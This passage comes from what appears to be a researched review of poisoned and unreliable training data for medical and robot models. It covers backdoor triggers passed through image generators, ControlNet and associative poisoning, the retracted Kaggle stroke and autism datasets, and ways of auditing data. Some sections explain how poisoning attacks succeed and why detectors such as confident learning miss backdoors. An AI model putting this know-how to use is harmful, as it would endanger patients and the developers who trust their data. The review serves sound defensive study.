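Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Chain Backdoor*, tested whether an image generator can pass a backdoor on to a classifier trained on its images. They added a hidden trigger pattern to the images of one class, such as airplanes, and trained a generator on the result. The generator learned to include the trigger in every airplane image. A user who asks for ordinary images then gets correctly labeled airplane images that contain the trigger, and a classifier trained on them learns to associate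 the trigger with airplanes.

Lu and colleagues mixed equal numbers of real and generated CIFAR-10 images, so that about 5% of the training images carried the trigger. With a striped pattern, the attack succeeded 99.6% of the time, compared with 96.8% when they poisoned real images directly. With a more detailed pattern, the success rate fell from 98.8% to 63.3% because the generator reproduced fine detail less faithfully. When only half of the generator's images of the target class had the stripes, the attack succeeded 76.3% of the time.

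The classifier with the striped backdoor scored 94.2% on clean images, slightly higher than the 93.8% for a classifier trained on real data alone. A developer who checked only whether the synthetic images improved accuracy would have kept them. The attack also worked on classifiers trained with five real and 800 synthetic images per class, a ratio that someone studying a rare disease might want to use.

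Most developers fine-tune a large pretrained generator, such as Stable Diffusion, instead of training one from scratch, and these generators were harder to poison. Ordinary fine-tuning on images with a detailed trigger gave an attack success rate of only 2.5%, because pretrained generators compress and smooth away fine patterns. Lu and colleagues raised the rate to 46.5% by redesigning the trigger and the training procedure. For detailed triggers, an attacker may need to control the generator's training, not just contribute images.

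*TEMPO-Diffusion* (Aiken, Branco et al., 2026) tested a similar attack on traffic signs, which is more directly relevant to vehicles and robots. When a user requested one type of sign, the image generator sometimes drew another type with a magenta square on it, and the image entered the dataset under the requested label. The attacker needed no access to the generator after its release.

On a set of Canadian and US signs, this happened for 2.7% of requested images of the affected type. At that rate, a dataset with 1,000 images for each of 40 types would contain about 27 poisoned images. A classifier trained on such a dataset made the attacker's chosen mistake in 100% of tests with the square, and its accuracy on clean signs was 97.5%, compared with 98.2% without poisoning. With a faster image generation method, the attack success rate was 54%. The researchers chose a conspicuous square so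 that they could count it automatically. A person checking the images might well notice both the square and the wrong sign.

Neither study used medical images. Together they show that a poisoned generator can backdoor a classifier, but not how often a trigger would survive in a generator of X-rays or tissue slides.

### Attacks tested only on generators

In *Losing Control*, Lapid and Dubin (2025) poisoned ControlNet, an add-on that makes an image generator follow a guide image such as a line drawing. When the guide contained a small logo, the generator produced a pornographic image instead of the requested one. After they poisoned 1% of 1,000 training images, the attack succeeded 64% to 98% of the time, depending on the dataset and the generator. They didn't train a classifier on the generated images. The attack would affect a developer's synthetic training data only if the guides contained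 the logo, and the developer would probably notice the pornographic images.

The attack by Mohus, Li and Yang (2025), in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, would be harder to see. It changes how often two features occur together while keeping the frequency of each the same. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 X-rays, half of them from women and half showing pneumonia, with no link between the two. An attacker replaces 300 images:

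| | Pneumonia before | Healthy before | Pneumonia after | Healthy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 250 | 250 | 100 | 400 |
| Men | 250 | 250 | 400 | 100 |

The dataset still has 500 women and 500 cases of pneumonia, so checking each feature separately would find nothing wrong, but the correlation between being male and having pneumonia has risen from 0 to 0.6.

Mohus and colleagues tested this on photographs of faces and food. In one experiment with faces, the correlation between an open mouth and lipstick in the generated images rose from 0.13 to 0.48, with no clear change in image quality or in how often either feature appeared. The attack requires changing far more of the training data than a backdoor does. They replaced 58% of the training images in another face experiment, and when they tested smaller amounts, the effect was statistically clear only above 10%.

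They suggest that an attacker could link a diagnosis to one sex this way, but they didn't test the effect on a classifier. That would require training a diagnostic model on the generated images and comparing its errors on real women and real men.

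## Dubious public datasets traced into papers and clinics

The researchers in the experiments described so far knew which records were wrong because they had altered them. Outside the laboratory, someone has to notice that a dataset looks odd and then find out who has used it. The best-traced cases involve Kaggle, a Google-owned site where anyone can upload data. It hosts more than 550,000 datasets, according to The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets*.

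### A stroke detector trained on celebrities

A Kaggle folder called "droopy" contained 1,024 photographs of faces, supposedly of people who had had a stroke, which often makes one side of the face droop. Adrian Barnett, a statistician at Queensland University of Technology (QUT) in Australia, and his doctoral student Alexander Gibson found pictures of Sylvester Stallone as Rambo, George Clooney, Angelina Jolie and Daniel Craig in the folder, often in several copies, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes*. The uploader had described the images as showing "different patients". Barnett and Gibson used reverse image searches and found that many of the faces belonged to people with Bell's palsy, a paralysis of the facial nerve that is not a stroke.

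The pseudonymous blogger Smut Clyde (2026), in *Burt! This bloke won’t Kaggle!*, also found drawings, a crying infant and many "before" and "after" pictures from a plastic surgeon's website. The blog is scornful, but it quotes the uploader, who openly described the images as "collected from google images" for an experiment in generating pictures. The folder might be adequate for practising with an image generator, but problems began when other people treated its title as a diagnosis of the people pictured.

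In December 2025, *Scientific Reports* published a paper by Mohamed, Amer and colleagues on a model that would watch for early signs of stroke and allow "rapid clinical intervention". They trained the model on the droopy folder and a second Kaggle set of faces. Smut Clyde traced the second set to an AI researcher's collection on another site, which someone had copied without permission, and found at least two more papers that used the set.

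Doctors need to tell Bell's palsy from a stroke quickly, because a stroke may need treatment within hours. One clue is that Bell's palsy usually weakens the forehead and most strokes do not. A model that learns from Bell's palsy photographs labelled "stroke" is trained to ignore this clue. Such labels resemble the plausible mistakes in the tissue-slide experiments, and a test on other photographs from the same folder would count the model's wrong answers as correct.

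Retraction Watch, which tracks withdrawn papers, asked the journal's publisher about the study in May 2026, and the journal added a warning. It retracted the paper on 29 June. According to the notice, the editors could no longer verify the dataset through its original source, and the dataset appeared to contain identifiable faces with no information on ethical oversight or confirmed diagnoses. The journal also took down the text to protect the people pictured.

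Barnett told Kaggle that the dataset was scientific nonsense, but Kaggle didn't remove it. He then matched four of its photographs, some apparently showing a minor, to an old paper in the *Journal of the Canadian Dental Association*. The journal complained about copyright, and by July Kaggle had deleted the dataset, according to Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement*. The page now shows an error message with no explanation. Kaggle notifies the uploader of a removal, but it didn't answer a question about how it informs people who use the data. At least two other papers published in 2026 used the dataset.

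### Two tables of patients nobody can trace

Barnett and Gibson came across the faces after studying two other Kaggle datasets, one on stroke and one on diabetes. Both are tables. Each row of the stroke table lists a supposed patient's characteristics, such as body mass index and smoking status. Models trained on these tables are not perception models, but the team followed the data into papers, reviews and tools, and nobody seems to have traced a medical image set this way.

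Gibson, White and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, identified peer-reviewed studies that had used the two tables to build clinical prediction models. They counted 124 studies in their February preprint and 125 in the final version, published in *BMC Medicine* in June. Researchers in 32 countries wrote these studies. Because the count starts from two datasets already known to be popular, it can't show what share of all prediction models rest on dubious data.

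The team checked the tables against nine items on data origin from TRIPOD+AI, a checklist for reporting prediction models. The items cover basic facts such as when, where, why and how the data was collected. Both tables scored zero out of nine, according to QUT (2026).

The tables also looked wrong, with thousands of duplicated patients and very few missing values. Real hospital records have many gaps because doctors don't order every test for every patient, and two people seldom share a whole row of measurements. According to a *Nature* report quoted in Duke AI Health's *AI Health Roundup* (2026), these oddities led the team to suspect that someone had fabricated the data. They don't prove it, since a copying error can duplicate rows and someone may have deleted incomplete records before uploading the file. Gibson and colleagues conclude only that nobody can verify that the data are authentic,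 which is reason enough not to use them on patients.

Duplicates also inflate test scores. If a developer randomly assigns 80% of the rows to training and the rest to testing, and a test row has one exact copy elsewhere in the table, that copy has an 80% chance of being in the training set. A correct prediction on the test row may then reflect only memorization.

The next table shows how far the models had spread.

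| Use of the two datasets or the resulting models | Count |
|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed prediction model studies | 125 |
| Review articles citing the models | 86 |
| Models with evidence of use in clinical practice | 3 |
| Further models built into computer or phone tools | 11 |
| Models cited in a medical device patent | 1 |
| Studies cited in policy documents | 0 |

Two of the 11 tools, both stroke risk calculators, were still online when The Medical Republic reported on the study. Anyone could enter their details and get a risk estimate based on patient data that may have been fabricated.

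The evidence of clinical use seems to come from the papers themselves. Retraction Watch describes one paper in which the researchers said a hospital in Indonesia would use their model, another in which they claimed a successful stroke diagnosis, and a third in which they said they were deploying their model at a local heart clinic. These are probably the three in the table. Researchers promoting a model may exaggerate how close it is to use, and their statements don't show how many patients the model assessed or whether it harmed any of them. Still, the researchers plainly meant their models for patients. Practical recommendations appeared in 67% of the stroke papers and 80% of the diabetes papers. Most of the papers had no ethics statement.

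Barnett calls the citations in reviews a "laundering effect". A review typically lists each study's algorithm and accuracy, and a reader who relies on it may never look up the data. *The most efficient machine learning algorithms in stroke prediction*, a systematic review, included ten articles based on Kaggle data, three based on electronic health records and two based on disease registries. Kaggle hosts more than one stroke dataset, so these ten may not all use the suspicious table. But if most of the compared studies rely on uploaded data of uncertain origin, the review's ranking of algorithms may not hold for real patients.

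### How authors and Kaggle defended the data

Several papers gave conflicting sources for the stroke table. Two attributed it to clinics in Bangladesh, another to clinical volunteers, another to "prestigious healthcare organizations" including the WHO, and another to health records from the consultancy McKinsey. Barnett thinks most of these authors were lying, though some may have repeated what they had read elsewhere.

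Another defence was that other researchers had used the same data. When Barnett and Gibson criticised one paper on PubPeer, a site for comments on published research, its corresponding author listed 25 other articles that used the dataset and called it "a commonly accepted resource". Those articles all depend on one file, so they add no evidence that its patients are real. *Scientific Reports* retracted the paper in April because the authors couldn't show where the data came from or whether it was accurate.

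In July 2026, a new preprint justified using the stroke table on the grounds that it was "widely adopted", with more than 100 published articles. That figure came from the work in which Barnett and his colleagues warned against the table.

Kaggle replied that it relies on uploaders to describe their data and that synthetic data on the site is "entirely legitimate". It said the datasets were meant for benchmarking and development, not as evidence for medical decisions, and didn't break its terms of service. This is a reasonable defence of hosting invented patient records, which are useful for teaching and for testing software, but a weaker one of hosting them without a clear label. A Kaggle representative told Gibson that the company was working on better ways to highlight synthetic data, and that it was unclear what response he wanted. Kaggle awards rankings and badges to people who upload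 popular datasets, which gives them a reason to make a dataset look useful but little reason to document it.

Researchers can use such a table honestly. *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation* used a public table of 1,000 records and stated that the table's documentation didn't show whether the records came from real patients, a simulation or a mixture of both. The paper therefore treated the table only as a benchmark for comparing methods.

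By 10 July 2026, journals had retracted seven articles that used the stroke or diabetes table, equal to about 6% of the 125 studies. Gibson and colleagues had recommended removing both tables, but the stroke table was still on Kaggle at the end of that month.

### Children's faces labelled autistic

A set of children's photographs spread in much the same way. In 2019, a retired engineer uploaded the 2,940 pictures to Kaggle, half labelled autistic and half not. He had taken the photos labelled autistic from websites about autism and the rest from across the internet. He wanted to train a model to detect autism from a face, but nobody had verified the diagnoses or asked the families for consent.

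Relabelling the pictures wouldn't fix the problem with how he collected them. If the two halves come from different kinds of websites, they probably differ in lighting, cropping, age or picture quality. A classifier can learn to use these differences as an accidental trigger and score well on held-out pictures from the same set, even if faces carry no information about autism.

Kaggle eventually removed the dataset, but the engineer reposted it on Google Drive and other users uploaded their own copies. According to Smut Clyde, one copy had grown to 3,374 pictures, with new faces of even less clear origin. The Transmitter's *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications* identified at least 90 publications that cited some version. A paper can cite a dataset without training a model on it, so this count is only a rough measure of use.

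The scandal broke in late 2025 after a reviewer noticed the problem at the publication stage (Dominy, 2026, *Data Governance Lessons From an Unvalidated Dataset*). By March 2026, Springer Nature had retracted 38 papers, conference proceedings and book chapters (Becker's Behavioral Health, *Springer Nature retracts 38 papers over autism dataset*). *PLOS One* retracted and removed two similar papers in December 2025, while *Heliyon* issued only an expression of concern about a study that used the enlarged copy. The study's authors said they hadn't known about the problems.

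Many of the papers had appeared in computer science journals and conferences. In remarks quoted by MedicalBrief, Springer Nature's head of research integrity, Tim Kersjes, suggested that such venues may be less alert to ethical and privacy concerns than psychiatry or paediatrics journals. A computer science reviewer might check the network and the test scores carefully but assume that someone else had checked the children's diagnoses. Graham Walker, who runs a company that makes clinical decision tools, said of the stroke and diabetes tables that "each layer assumed the previous one had done the work."

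### COVID-19 scans and other medical images

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, few hospitals had seen the disease, so researchers assembled public X-ray collections from whatever images they could find. In 2021, Roberts and colleagues examined 62 studies that used machine learning to diagnose COVID-19 or predict its course from chest X-rays or CT scans. They judged that flawed methods or biased data made all of the models unfit for clinical use.

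Some of the studies compared adults with COVID-19 to patients from a public pneumonia collection of children aged one to five. A model can do well on this mixture by telling adults from children. Each scan may be genuine and correctly labeled, so checking images one by one wouldn't reveal the fault, which comes from combining the collections.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee found similar shortcuts in X-ray classifiers the same year. Their models did much worse on images from other hospitals, and relied partly on text markers on the X-rays and the position of the patient's shoulders. The biostatistician Ben Van Calster told Retraction Watch that most of the COVID-19 prediction models he had studied had a high risk of bias, and that the image-based ones had the worst data problems.

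Kaggle remains a major source of medical images for research. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* covered 213 studies. About 30.5% used image sets hosted on Kaggle, the most common source, and 16 studies (7.5%) didn't name their dataset. The review gives no error rate for the Kaggle collections, and a scan isn't false just because it is hosted there. However, many of the research groups combined public datasets, which may contain copies of the same scans.

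Labels can be wrong even when a dataset's origin is known. The X-rays in ChestX-ray14 and MIMIC-CXR came from known hospitals, yet Oakden-Rayner and Agudelo-Londoño and colleagues documented errors in their labels. Such errors are harder to correct when the origin is unknown, because nobody can check the patient's record at the hospital.

Some papers don't establish which images they used. Smut Clyde examined several studies of diabetic eye disease, which doctors diagnose from photographs of the retina. *GRIFD* (2025) listed three sources for its photographs: an online record that contained no data, a Kaggle competition and a set of 100 images that didn't match the paper's description. *Transfer Learning-Based Model for Diabetic Retinopathy Diagnosis Using Retinal Images* (2022) reported using a large American collection, but its example pictures came from a Saudi study published in 2012.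 The journal later added a citation of the Saudi study. Smut Clyde suspects that paper mills, businesses that sell authorship of ready-made papers, are behind many such studies and that some of the models never existed. The mismatches are consistent with that suspicion but could also result from very careless work.

Authors can also misdescribe genuine data. In *Our dataset does not contain EEG data*, Wolsink (2026) found three papers that claimed to detect lies from brain waves using one of Wolsink's public datasets, which has no brain-wave recordings. Within three days of a public comment, the publisher decided to retract. Retraction Watch's *When open data are misused* (2026) describes how the psychologist Dorothy Bishop was asked to review a paper and recognised from its abstract that it used brain scans she had published. When a dataset has a known owner, someone can object to its misuse.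 The people in the droopy folder had no one to do this for them until Barnett traced four of the pictures to a journal.

### Faults in shared robot recordings

The people who assembled shared robot data, by contrast, published its faults themselves. Hugging Face's *Lerobot Community Datasets v3* is a successor to the volunteer recordings used to train SmolVLA. It includes 791 of the initial 851 datasets, with 50,622 demonstrations on 46 types of robot.

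The team removed about 15 to 20 datasets because video files were missing, and about 10 to 15 because the data had the wrong type. These reasons account for only 25 to 35 of the 60 missing datasets. The team repaired another 16 that had failed during format conversion. Datasets with more than three camera views caused thousands of errors until the team limited each step to three images.

Most of these faults were found because they crashed the training program, and faults that don't cause a crash can easily remain in the data. For instance, some image times didn't match the times in the movement record, so the software used the nearest available image and training continued. If several images are missing, the nearest one may show the gripper still open when the recorded movement assumes it has already closed. Many datasets also had frame rates other than the standard 30 images a second. The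 time between images is twice as long at 15 images a second as at 30, so a model that ignores the difference could learn the wrong speed.

An earlier list, Hugging Face's *LeRobot Community Datasets* (2025), includes demonstrations with a single image, recordings that volunteers had partly deleted without updating the index, and different formats for the movements of the same type of robot. It advises volunteers to keep the camera off the "leader arm", which an operator moves by hand while the robot copies it. If the arm is visible, a model might learn to follow it instead of looking at the task, and then fail when no operator is there.

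None of the listed checks is designed to detect tampering. The reversed movements in *State Backdoor* would load without an error, as would a demonstration with a trigger word and a complete set of files. One volunteer could also supply a large share of the data. The most active contributor provided 57 datasets, or 7.2% of the collection, and nothing suggests that any of them were tampered with. In the experiment on the SmolVLA arm, however, poisoned demonstrations making up 0.9% of the training data were enough for the attack to work. A dishonest contributor who supplied a similar number of datasets could exceed that percentage alone, although nobody has tested whether the same attack works on a collection this varied.

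### Careless data or a deliberate attack?

The cases above, followed up to December 2026, involve careless, copied, misdescribed or possibly invented data. Nothing in them suggests that anyone was trying to make a model misbehave, and an uploader who wants badges or an author who wants another publication gains nothing from a backdoor. If somebody invented the stroke and diabetes patients, they may have meant to deceive, but it would be data poisoning only if they aimed to change what models learn.

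These cases can't settle whether anyone has poisoned a medical or robotic dataset elsewhere, and even a complete lack of reported attacks would be weak evidence. Suppose there have been n attacks, and each has the same independent chance d of somebody discovering it, recognising it as deliberate and making it public. The probability that the public has heard of none is

(1 − d)^n

With ten attacks and d = 50%, this is about 0.1%, so silence would be reassuring. With d = 5%, it is about 60%, so silence would be little reassurance. Nobody has measured d, but there are good reasons to think it is low.

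Anyone who scrolled through the droopy folder could see the celebrities in it, yet the researchers, reviewers and editors let it pass. A clean-label attack would be far harder to spot, and a backdoor wouldn't produce the poor test results that usually prompt people to re-examine the data.

Proving intent is harder still, because an X-ray with the wrong label looks the same whether a technician clicked the wrong box or wanted the model to miss pneumonia. Telling the two apart would require access logs, earlier versions of the file or a pattern too regular to be accidental. Public repositories often lack such records, and when Kaggle removes a dataset, its page doesn't show whether the reason was copyright, privacy or something else. A hospital might have the logs but would have reasons to keep an incident private.

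It is also plausible that attacks are rare. Someone who poisons a public dataset can't control who will use it, and must wait for a developer to train a model on it, a hospital to adopt that model and the trigger to appear. Most people with access to a hospital's computers could commit easier crimes. But this argument is about motives, and it applies less to an insider who knows which model the hospital will train on its archive.

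No one knows how common careless or invented data is. Barnett's team plans to audit 100 Kaggle datasets to find out whether the ones they came across were unusual. If they choose the datasets at random and 30 are unsuitable for medical research, the true share of unsuitable datasets would probably be between about 21% and 40%. An audit of origins and plausibility would find datasets like the droopy folder, but it could miss a set of genuine scans with a few expertly altered images.

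## Tests of methods that audit a dataset before training

Before training, a developer can check where the records came from, whether any are duplicates, whether the images look edited and whether the labels are right. These checks range from a few minutes of computation to having doctors look at the images again. Researchers have tested several of them on medical images and robot recordings, but nearly always using data with accidental faults rather than deliberate poisoning.

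### Origins and fingerprints

The first step is to check the dataset's documentation for who collected the records, where, when, why and how. Gibson and colleagues turned these questions into a score out of nine, which was enough to reject the stroke and diabetes tables on Kaggle. Documentation can be false, so a careful developer would also ask the named hospital whether it released the data.

A developer who trusts the hospital still needs to know that the files haven't changed since the hospital released them. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file into a short fingerprint, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different one. If the hospital publishes the fingerprints, the developer can compute them again from the downloaded files and check that they match. This would expose images swapped after the release, which is a risk with datasets like LAION-400M that only list web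 addresses. An attacker who can replace the images might also replace the list of fingerprints. The hospital can prevent this by signing the list with a secret key, so that anyone can verify the signature but only the hospital can produce it. *Navigating the unseen peril* recommends digital signatures or a blockchain to establish where medical images come from.

Neither fingerprints nor signatures help if a record was wrong from the start. If a technician slips a poisoned scan into the archive before the hospital signs it, the scan gets a valid signature. Fingerprints must also cover the labels, because an attacker who flips labels leaves the images untouched.

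### Copies

Fingerprints can also find exact copies within a dataset. Li, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Duplication Auditing in National-Scale Neuroimaging Repositories*, searched 95,129 brain scans pooled from 21 datasets. They computed each fingerprint from the image alone, ignoring the file's header and orientation. In a test on 100 scans, all 300 copies with unchanged image content matched their originals, but none of the 100 copies with a single altered voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) did. Fingerprints can therefore reveal tampering, but they cannot find a copy that someone has resized or compressed.

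The team trained a network to give scans of one person similar features, in order to find such copies and different scans of the same person. The network flagged 9,802 pairs of scans filed under different patient identifiers, and one researcher accepted 5,123 of them as probable matches. About 6% of the 40,218 identifiers belonged to a person who also had another identifier. The search found all 54 pairs of records that genetic data had already shown to come from the same person.

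The search took 165 hours of computing, but the researcher spent 4.5 hours on the review, less than two seconds per pair. The genetic test shows that the search misses few duplicates, but it doesn't show how many of the accepted pairs really match. When another university ran the same software on its own scans, a stricter reviewer accepted only 9% of the proposed pairs.

Duplicates inflate test scores. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which brain scans had random labels, so there was nothing real to learn. When slices of one person's scan appeared in both the training and test sets, the model still scored above 93%. When the researchers kept each person's slices in the same set, it scored about 50%, the same as guessing.

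Asare (2026), in *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models*, found a milder version of this in a popular set of brain tumour images assembled from three older sets. Of the test images, 36% had a near-duplicate in the training data. Six models scored between 94.5% and 95.6% on the full test set, but between 90.3% and 91.7% on the 773 test images without duplicates or shared patients. Removing duplicates affects some tumour types more than others, so the changed mix of images could explain some of this drop.

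Perceptual hashing, a common way to search for near-duplicates, gives similar fingerprints to images with similar patterns of light and dark. Brain scans share anatomy and dark backgrounds, so it also matches scans that aren't duplicates. Asare therefore checked the matches by comparing their pixels.

*CleanPatrick* (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2025) tested how well software could rank faulty images above the others in Fitzpatrick17k, a public set of 16,577 photographs of skin. To identify the faulty images, the team asked 933 medical crowd workers to look for three kinds of fault. Perceptual hashing was hardly better than guessing. SelfClean, which uses features from an encoder trained without labels, was the best method for two of the three faults.

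| Fault | Share of images | Standard method (AUROC) | SelfClean (AUROC) | Real faults in SelfClean's top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicates | 21% | Perceptual hashing, about 50% | 92% | 100% |
| Images that don't belong | 4% | Outlier detectors, 76–77% | 67% | 52% |
| Wrong labels | 32% | Confident learning, 48% | 58% | 35% or fewer |

Many of the duplicates were thumbnails, crops or second photographs of the same skin from another angle, which change the pattern of light and dark. The benchmark may be somewhat biased towards SelfClean, because the team used a similar encoder to choose the pairs the workers examined. The team therefore checked 450 more pairs chosen by other methods, and SelfClean kept its lead.

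A search for near-duplicates with different labels might also expose some backdoors by pairing poisoned copies with their originals. In BadNets, the poisoned images were copies of clean training images with a sticker and a false label, and the poisoned demonstrations in the SmolVLA study were altered copies of clean ones. Nobody appears to have tested such a search, and an attacker could avoid it by deleting the originals or using new images.

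### Image search, metadata and signs of editing

Reverse image search helped discredit Kaggle's stroke folder, but no published test appears to measure how many copied medical images it would find. It only works for images on the public web, and most hospital scans are not there. Uploading patients' images to a search engine could also breach their privacy.

Hospitals store scans in DICOM format, which records details such as the scanner's manufacturer and the slice thickness with each image. A developer can check whether these details fit the dataset's description. If every image of a disease came from one machine and every healthy image from another, a model could learn to recognise the machine rather than the disease. A table of ages would have revealed the problem in the COVID-19 collections that mixed adult patients with small children.

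*Navigating the unseen peril* points out that converting scans to ordinary picture files has removed these details from many public datasets. Keeping them may put patients' privacy at risk. The details are also easy to edit, so this check is better at catching careless mixing than forgery.

Image forensics is the search for traces of editing in an image's pixels, such as repeated patches, an area whose noise differs from the rest, or patterns typical of image generators. There also appear to be no published tests of it on medical training sets. Shrinking an image to 224 by 224 pixels, as CheXNet's developers did, may erase the traces, and hospital software may leave similar ones when it crops a scan or adds a side marker. Image forensics cannot detect a false label on a genuine X-ray.

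### Outliers

A developer can use an encoder to turn every image into a list of features, then look for images that lie far from all the others. The skin photographs included 613 images that didn't belong, such as diagrams, laboratory equipment and pictures too blurred to use. Standard outlier detectors ranked these better overall, but SelfClean placed more of them near the top of its list, so a reviewer with time for only 100 images would do better with SelfClean. Of the 100 images it ranked most suspicious, 52 didn't belong, compared with about four in a random sample of 100.

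Outlier detection depends on faults being rare and unlike one another. It may fail on a group of similar faults, such as the seven scratches in the factory example. An encoder that has not learned to respond to a small white square represents a chest X-ray containing one much like other chest X-rays.

### Confident learning

Confident learning is a method for finding labels that conflict with a model's predictions. The developer splits the data into, for example, five parts, trains a model on four and uses it to score the fifth. Repeating this for each part gives every image a score from a model that was not trained on it.

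If the images labelled pneumonia get an average pneumonia probability of 0.7, that average becomes the threshold for pneumonia. The method then flags the label of an image labelled normal as probably wrong if the image gets 0.8. An image labelled normal that gets 0.6 passes, even though its pneumonia probability is above 0.5. Using the average instead of a fixed cutoff of 0.5 allows for models whose probabilities for a disease are generally too high or too low.

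On the skin photographs, confident learning was no better than guessing. Uncertainty in the benchmark's answers may explain part of this result. Three dermatologists agreed only moderately on which labels were clearly wrong, and their majority opinion matched the crowd workers' answers for 67% of the images they checked. The scoring model may also have been weak, because there were 114 diagnoses and some had few examples. But SelfClean reached 58% on the same images, so uncertain answers can't fully explain confident learning's result.

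Confident learning also misses many label errors, even when most of the images it flags are mislabeled. Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) observed this on several medical image datasets in *Adaptive Label Error Detection*. Their method, ALED, fits a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to the features of each class and flags an image if the other class's distribution fits it much better. In one example, a model made 33.8% fewer test errors after further training on labels corrected with ALED.

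Outside medicine, *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) compared confident learning with a human review of 40,000 scanned documents. The reviewers found wrong or doubtful labels on 11.8% of the pages. Confident learning caught less than a quarter of the wrong labels and underestimated the error rate by a factor of two to six. There appear to be no published tests on factory inspection images.

Confident learning takes a fair amount of computation because it requires extra training. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026), which used everyday images, it needed four more models and about 23 minutes on a graphics processor. The paper's own method used the model the developer had already trained and checked 5,000 images in 14 seconds.

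### Why confident learning can miss a backdoor

Suppose an attacker adds 250 X-rays that show pneumonia and a white square, all labelled normal. In each round of confident learning, the scoring model trains on about 200 of them and learns to associate the square with the normal label. It then gives the other 50 a pneumonia probability of perhaps 0.05. That low probability matches their labels, so the method flags none of them.

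If the attacker had added too few images for the model to learn the backdoor, the model would still recognise the pneumonia, and confident learning would flag the false labels. The method is therefore most likely to find this kind of poisoning when the attack has failed. A developer could avoid this problem by training the scoring model on trusted images from elsewhere, but that would not help with clean-label poisoning, where the labels match what the images show.

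Consistent labeling mistakes cause the same problem without an attacker. Agudelo-Londoño and colleagues checked public chest X-ray labels and found that they omitted nearly every enlarged heart. A scoring model trained on such labels would reproduce nearly all of the mistakes.

### Few poisoned images among many

Even a detector that catches most poisoned images can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 250 of 1,000,000 images are poisoned, and a hypothetical detector catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the clean images. It flags about 238 poisoned images and 9,998 clean ones, so only about 2.3% of the flagged images are poisoned. The same detector would be more useful on a smaller dataset with the same number of poisoned images, because it would flag fewer clean ones.

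| Images in dataset | Poisoned | Poisoned and flagged | Clean but flagged | Poisoned share of flagged images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 250 | 238 | 9,998 | 2.3% |
| 10,000 | 250 | 238 | 98 | 71% |

At 30 seconds per image, checking the 10,200 flagged images would take about 85 hours. Even then, the reviewer would probably miss the poisoned images if the attacker changed only faint details.

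The developer could instead delete everything the detector flags. In the larger dataset, this removes 1% of the clean images and leaves about 12 poisoned ones, which may be too few for a backdoor to work. In experiments by Carlini and Terzis on datasets of two million images or more, the backdoor was already weaker with 75 poisoned images. But detectors tend to flag unusual images, so the deleted 1% could include images of many of the rare diseases the model most needs to learn.

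### Relabelling a sample

The most expensive check is to have experts examine the images again. A random sample is usually enough to find common mistakes. If 1% of the images are mislabeled, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. But if only 250 images in a million are poisoned, the chance of including one is about 7%, and an expert who saw it might take it for an ordinary mistake.

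Relabelling is most useful for mistakes that run through the whole dataset, because these are common and a model trained on the data will repeat them. Agudelo-Londoño and colleagues checked a sample of X-rays that they had chosen so that half showed an enlarged heart. Among the 1,998 with the public label "No Finding", 979 (49%) showed one, so the label was almost no help in ruling out the condition. A classifier they trained on 1,453 relabelled X-rays reached an AUROC of 85.3%. They didn't train one on the public labels for comparison, because those labels marked too few enlarged hearts to learn from.

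Experts also make mistakes. Chaudhry and colleagues cite estimates that radiologists err in 3% to 5% of their daily work and, on some tasks, disagree in about a quarter of cases. A developer who has two experts label each image independently can at least measure how often they disagree.

### Robot recordings

The images, joint readings and movements in a robot recording have to match in time, which gives a developer more to check. The simplest test is to look for unusually long gaps between images. *HubEgo-100K* (2026), a collection of first-person videos of skilled work for training robots, reports that 5.5% of recordings have at least one gap more than 1.5 times the normal length. It also reports that the timing drifts by more than 0.155 seconds in one recording out of 20, or about five images at 30 images a second.

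A delay between commands and motion is harder to notice, because each series looks normal by itself. *UniWAM* (2026) finds the delay by shifting the recorded commands against the recorded joint positions until the two curves match best. It also removes black, blurred and long frozen stretches of video. Before removing a still stretch, it checks the joint readings and commands, so that it keeps moments such as the gripper closing. The poisoned demonstrations in the SmolVLA study would probably be removed, because they repeated one image while the arm was told to hold one position.

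Dataset audits have found serious faults in well-known public collections. *ZERITH V2.5* (2026) reports a delay of about one second in AgiBot World Beta, duplicated position and command values in RoboMIND, and camera images that are not synchronized with movements in RoboChallenge. A model trained on data with a one-second delay could learn to close the gripper a second too early or too late.

People watching the videos would not catch all of these problems. *RoboMIND 2.0* (2025) describes a review in which staff checked each video against twelve criteria, including unintended contact and irregular motion. Duplicated numbers in a file aren't visible in a video, so software checks are still necessary.

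A recording can also be perfectly timed but contain the wrong arm positions. In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), a robot with miscalibrated joint sensors failed all 30 of its trials. The paper recommends checking each robot before use by moving it to a known position and comparing its readings with the correct values. *AIRoA MoMa* (2026) describes fixing such faults during collection instead of filtering the data afterwards. The team corrected sensor errors that had made trained robots drift slowly, and stopped losing images by recording on the robot instead of over the network.

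Automatic checks can also be too strict. A user of the free tool *Calibra v0.7.1* tried it on six public datasets, and it gave all six a critical warning about the robot's motion. Yet a robot model trained on one of them had succeeded in 83% of 500 trials. Scripted movements were much jerkier than a human operator's, which is normal but looked like a fault. The tool's camera checks did not run because they couldn't read the video format, and the results file didn't mention this, so a developer could easily have assumed that the cameras had passed.

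Most of these checks ignore the written instruction. *Auditing Instruction-Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations* (Holk, Takanami and colleagues, 2026) tested a method called MMPF, which looks for recordings in which the robot does something sensible but the instruction describes another task. MMPF compares each recording with the 30 most similar ones and with the average recording of each task. It does this separately for each camera and for the robot's joint data, then gives more weight to whichever source points clearly to one task.

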